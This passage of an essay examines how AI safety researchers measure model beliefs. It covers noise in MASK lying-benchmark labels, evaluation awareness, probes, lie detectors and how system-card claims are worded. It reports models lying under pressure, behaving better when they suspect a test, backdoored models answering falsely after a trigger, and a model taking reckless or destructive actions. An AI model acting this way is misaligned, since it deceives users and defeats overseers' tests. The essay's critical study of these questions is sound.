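These rates are only as good as the belief labels. Suppose that a model really lies in 20% of examples, that all the propositions are yes-or-no, and that the benchmark records the wrong belief in a random 10% of examples. It will then miss a tenth of the lies and count a tenth of the honest answers as lies:

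measured rate = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26.

Of every 26 answers that it counts as lies, 8 are honest. For a true lying rate *t* and an error rate *e*, the formula is

measured rate = *t* + *e*(1 − 2*t*).

A model that never lies would therefore appear to lie 10% of the time. The errors also make models look more alike, since true rates of 5% and 20% would be measured as 14% and 26%. The overestimate is slightly larger for numerical propositions. A lie about the exact poverty rate will usually differ from both the wrongly recorded belief and the real one, so the benchmark still detects nearly all the lies, and a true rate of 20% would be measured as about 28%.

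### What repetition fixes and what it doesn't

Asking three times protects well against random errors. If each neutral answer has an independent 10% chance of misrepresenting the belief, all three will be right in 72.9% of examples and all three wrong in 0.1%. The benchmark sets aside the other 27% as "no belief", and about one in 730 of the remaining labels is wrong.

But a model can't lie under this definition if its answers are inconsistent, so inconsistency alone can make it look honest. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). They also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could count as lies, which could explain part of the correlation. The researchers also calculated lying rates that exclude examples without a consistent belief, and these rates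 are better for comparing large models with small ones.

Repetition doesn't help with errors that recur every time. To test the automatic judge, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and its verdicts on lying matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. But the people and the judge read the same replies, so their agreement can't show that the replies express what the model believes.

Prompts that change the model's belief cause another recurring error. Ren and colleagues avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might give a model a good reason to change its mind. But a role can also change a belief, and the neutral questions can't reveal this because the researchers ask them outside the role. If the pressure prompt really changed the model's belief in 10 of every 100 examples, and the model lied in another 20, the benchmark would report a lying rate of 30% rather than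 20%.

The benchmark has no belief questions for one of its six types of prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these prompts privately give the model the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The benchmark assumes that the model believes these facts. The prompt about the secret service agent who reassures the President is of this type. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. A model that thinks it is writing fiction might not believe the stated facts or be trying to mislead anyone.

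The benchmark also treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 in a claim and always gives its best guess. It will affirm the claim in every neutral prompt and pass the consistency check. If something in the pressure prompt lowers its credence to 0.45, its best guess changes, and the benchmark counts the new answer as a lie, with the same weight as a lie about the capital of France. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing well-documented facts, but a model may still be unsure about many of them.

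To check their labels, the researchers showed GPT-4o its own answers, tried to take it out of its role and asked about what it had said. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lying. This is some evidence that GPT-4o will disown the statements labelled as lies. It doesn't show that GPT-4o disbelieved them when it made them, since a model can also recognise that a sentence is false when reading it afterwards.

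In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and, in the same reply, give separate ratings for how likely the answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. On MASK and another benchmark, low ratings for correctness identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.89, even though the models had not been told to say anything false. The ratings stayed low when the same model saw the answer in a fresh conversation, which makes it less likely that MASK's contradictions are mostly honest changes of mind.

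But some models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly after a trigger, such as a morning timestamp, rated their false answers as probably correct. Either the trigger changed what the models believed or the ratings didn't reflect their beliefs. Asad and colleagues caution that such ratings don't directly establish an internal belief.

### Does the model believe it is in a test?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, so whether a model believes it is being tested matters for interpreting almost every other evaluation result.

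Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test in a simulated pharmacy. Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out what the test's designers wanted. Most transcripts contain nothing so explicit, so Anthropic used four measures.

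| Measure | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous statements | Whether the model mentioned, in its reasoning or its replies, that it might be in a test |
| Follow-up rating | The model's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the conversation was an artificial test, averaged over three replies |
| Probes | Activations on 300 sampled tokens, measured along three directions linked to testing, monitoring and acting differently when observed |
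| Descriptions of activations | The share of the same 300 tokens for which a tool that puts activations into words mentioned a test |

The last three showed high evaluation awareness across Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions. In those scenarios, the probes gave about the same readings as in real use, but the follow-up ratings and the descriptions indicated markedly more awareness. Anthropic reports that the measures correlate only weakly and show "substantial discrepancies". It suggests that they might capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or might be noisy or flawed.

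All four measures were higher for scenarios that another Claude model rated as more suspicious. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the measures track something real. That may be right, but a method that responded only to strange content would show the same pattern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, adds that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. (The critique concludes that some verdicts are too confident, but says this doesn't show the model is unsafe.) The same concern applies here, since Mythos 5 also acted as the investigator in the tests it took.

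Only the follow-up rating looks like a credence, but asking for it may change the belief it is meant to measure. Ramsey had the same worry about offering people bets. Anthropic notes that a model might conclude it is being tested only because someone has asked it to think carefully about whether it is.

### Why silence proves little

Anthropic believes that spontaneous statements underestimate evaluation awareness, and simple arithmetic shows how large the gap could be. Suppose one model believes it is in a test in 60% of conversations but mentions this in only a tenth of those. A second model believes it in 6% of conversations and always mentions it. Both will mention a test in 6% of transcripts. For the first model, a silent transcript lowers the probability that it held the belief only from 60% to

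0.60 × 0.90 / 0.94 ≈ 57%.

If a model doesn't mention a belief, researchers can count that as evidence that it lacks the belief only if they know how often it mentions the belief when it has it. To find that out, they would need another way to measure the belief.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared statements with probes in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe by averaging the difference in activations across 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then tested whether the probes could separate real users' messages from MASK prompts. AUROC was above 0.7 in each model's best layer but below 0.5 in some layers.

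They also collected 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's replies scored 0. The probe's reading hardly predicted which replies scored higher. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the largest correlation was no better than a random direction gave.

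Heidari and colleagues claim only that what a model represents can differ from what it puts into words. The results don't show that these models usually know they are in a test and keep quiet about it. Every prompt in the comparison came from a test, and nearly every score was 0, so the probe had little variation to predict. The researchers had also told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

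The probe may not measure a belief. MASK prompts differ from ordinary messages in topic and style, and a probe could detect those differences even if the model concluded nothing from them. Truth probes have the same problem. In a test, the belief "this is a test" is true, so a probe for the belief and a probe for the fact give the same readings. To separate them, researchers need tests that a model mistakes for real use and real conversations that it mistakes for tests.

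### Changing the suspected belief

Researchers can also change the activations and see how the model responds. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "AI evaluator" side, the average score rose by up to 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the direction affects what models write. But a direction that made the *topic* of evaluation more prominent would have the same effect, just as a direction for "cats" might make a model mention cats without changing its beliefs about them.

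Anthropic has better evidence about a related belief, that someone will grade the work. It weakened the corresponding directions in Mythos 5 during coding tasks from the model's training. The model then less often flagged minor decisions, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. None of these habits involves mentioning a grader, so a change of topic explains the result poorly. Anthropic also found much less sign of this belief in real use than in training. But when it rewrote the training tasks to look more like real use, the same habits declined while the measured belief fell only modestly, so something else must also influence them.

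Even a change in serious misconduct can be hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that an earlier model cooperated somewhat more with misuse when researchers suppressed its representations of being in a test. The model may have behaved better because it expected a test, in which case it would be less safe in real use. Or, as Anthropic suggests, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would run the same check on a real criminal's request.

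### The weak hope and the strong hope

Researchers need different things from a belief measurement depending on how they plan to use it. Cooney and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. It needn't detect lies, as long as its signal correlates with misbehaviour. The *strong hope* is that detectors will support high-confidence claims about beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that "model M does not believe it has goal G". A developer could then use that claim to argue that the model is safe to release.

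An invented example shows how different the two standards are. Auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model knows it has a hidden goal and is lying when it denies this. Their detector catches 40% of such lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, roughly like the better detectors tested on model organisms. If it flags the denial, the probability of a lie becomes

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 69%.

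If it doesn't, the probability becomes

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 6%.

A flag is an excellent reason to investigate, but the absence of one lowers the probability that the model is lying very little. Auditors who started at 50% would still be at 38% after a clean result. To reach 5%, they would need a detector that caught about 95% of such lies.

They would also need to know that the catch rate holds for the model they are evaluating. Cooney's team lays out the whole argument and marks the steps that need more research. A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a detector, make its lies easy to catch and save subtler ones for later. The researchers who train model organisms also have far less computing power and data than the developers of leading models, so their models may never tell lies as hard to detect as those that matter. The team judges the strong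 hope "well out of reach for current methods" and the weak hope more plausible.

Even if the strong hope were met, auditors would also have to look for bad goals directly, because a model could have a goal that it doesn't believe it has. Cooney and his colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

### Is it enough to predict behaviour?

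One can object that none of this matters much, because safety work aims to prevent harm, and harm comes from what models do. Cooney's team gives this as a reason to concentrate on the weak hope. Smith and colleagues accept something similar for flattery. A chatbot that flatters users may give them false beliefs, but developers can measure how often it does so and train it to stop, without deciding whether it intends to deceive anyone. Smolin and Wilder defend talk of belief largely because it helps to predict responses, so on their approach a measure of belief has to be justified by how well it predicts those responses.

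This reply is good where the behaviour is common and tests resemble real use, but much weaker for rare misconduct. If 1,000 independent tests find no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, or about 3,000 incidents in a million real conversations.

Planned misconduct is even harder to rule out, because more tests may not help. A model might never misbehave when it suspects a test, but misbehave 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of 1,000 trials, only 100 trials are informative, and there is a 13% chance that all of them will be clean. If it recognises every test, even a million clean trials would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

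A model's beliefs could inform safety evaluations because the same belief would guide the model in many situations. Cooney's team argues that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to know its goal in many contexts, so that it can pursue a consistent plan without getting caught. A single harmful action might be a mistake that never recurs, but it is a much stronger sign of further harmful actions if the model also knows it has a harmful goal.

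Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept all of this and treat the belief as a way to predict behaviour that nobody has sampled, but the prediction still needs testing. Smolin and Wilder could test theirs because their models answered thousands of ordinary questions. For a model that plans serious harm and hides it, researchers have no real examples to check a prediction against. Anthropic relies partly on a different argument, that its earlier models have behaved in real use broadly as it had predicted from tests, and that it would be surprising, though possible, for a similar new model to be very different. This argument from experience is reasonable and doesn't require measuring beliefs, but it gets weaker as new models become less like the old ones.

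### Wording the claims

Safety reports can avoid many of these problems by naming what researchers counted. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that "verbalized evaluation awareness" was higher than in earlier models. The word "verbalized" makes clear that the figure counts statements, and readers can decide what those statements show about belief.

Ren and colleagues wrote, in contrast, that "models are aware that they lied in self-reports". Their evidence came from one model's answers to a later question. It supports a narrower sentence: *When we later asked GPT-4o about its answers, in a prompt meant to end its role, its replies agreed with our labels in 83.6% of the cases we had labelled as honest or lying.*

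Heidari and colleagues concluded that "evaluation awareness is already present within base models". Base models have had no training as assistants, so it isn't obvious what they would be aware of. What the researchers found was this: *In the base versions of two Olmo models, a direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts separates MASK prompts from real users' messages better than chance.*

Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 results says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" implies that the model believes it is breaking a rule, but a representation of rule-breaking could be active because the model is considering whether a rule applies, or because the situation resembles stories about misconduct. Unless researchers have ruled these out,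 the sentence should describe the readings: *While the model took some of these actions, our tools found internal activity that we interpret as representing the actions as transgressive; we have not established that the model believed they were.*
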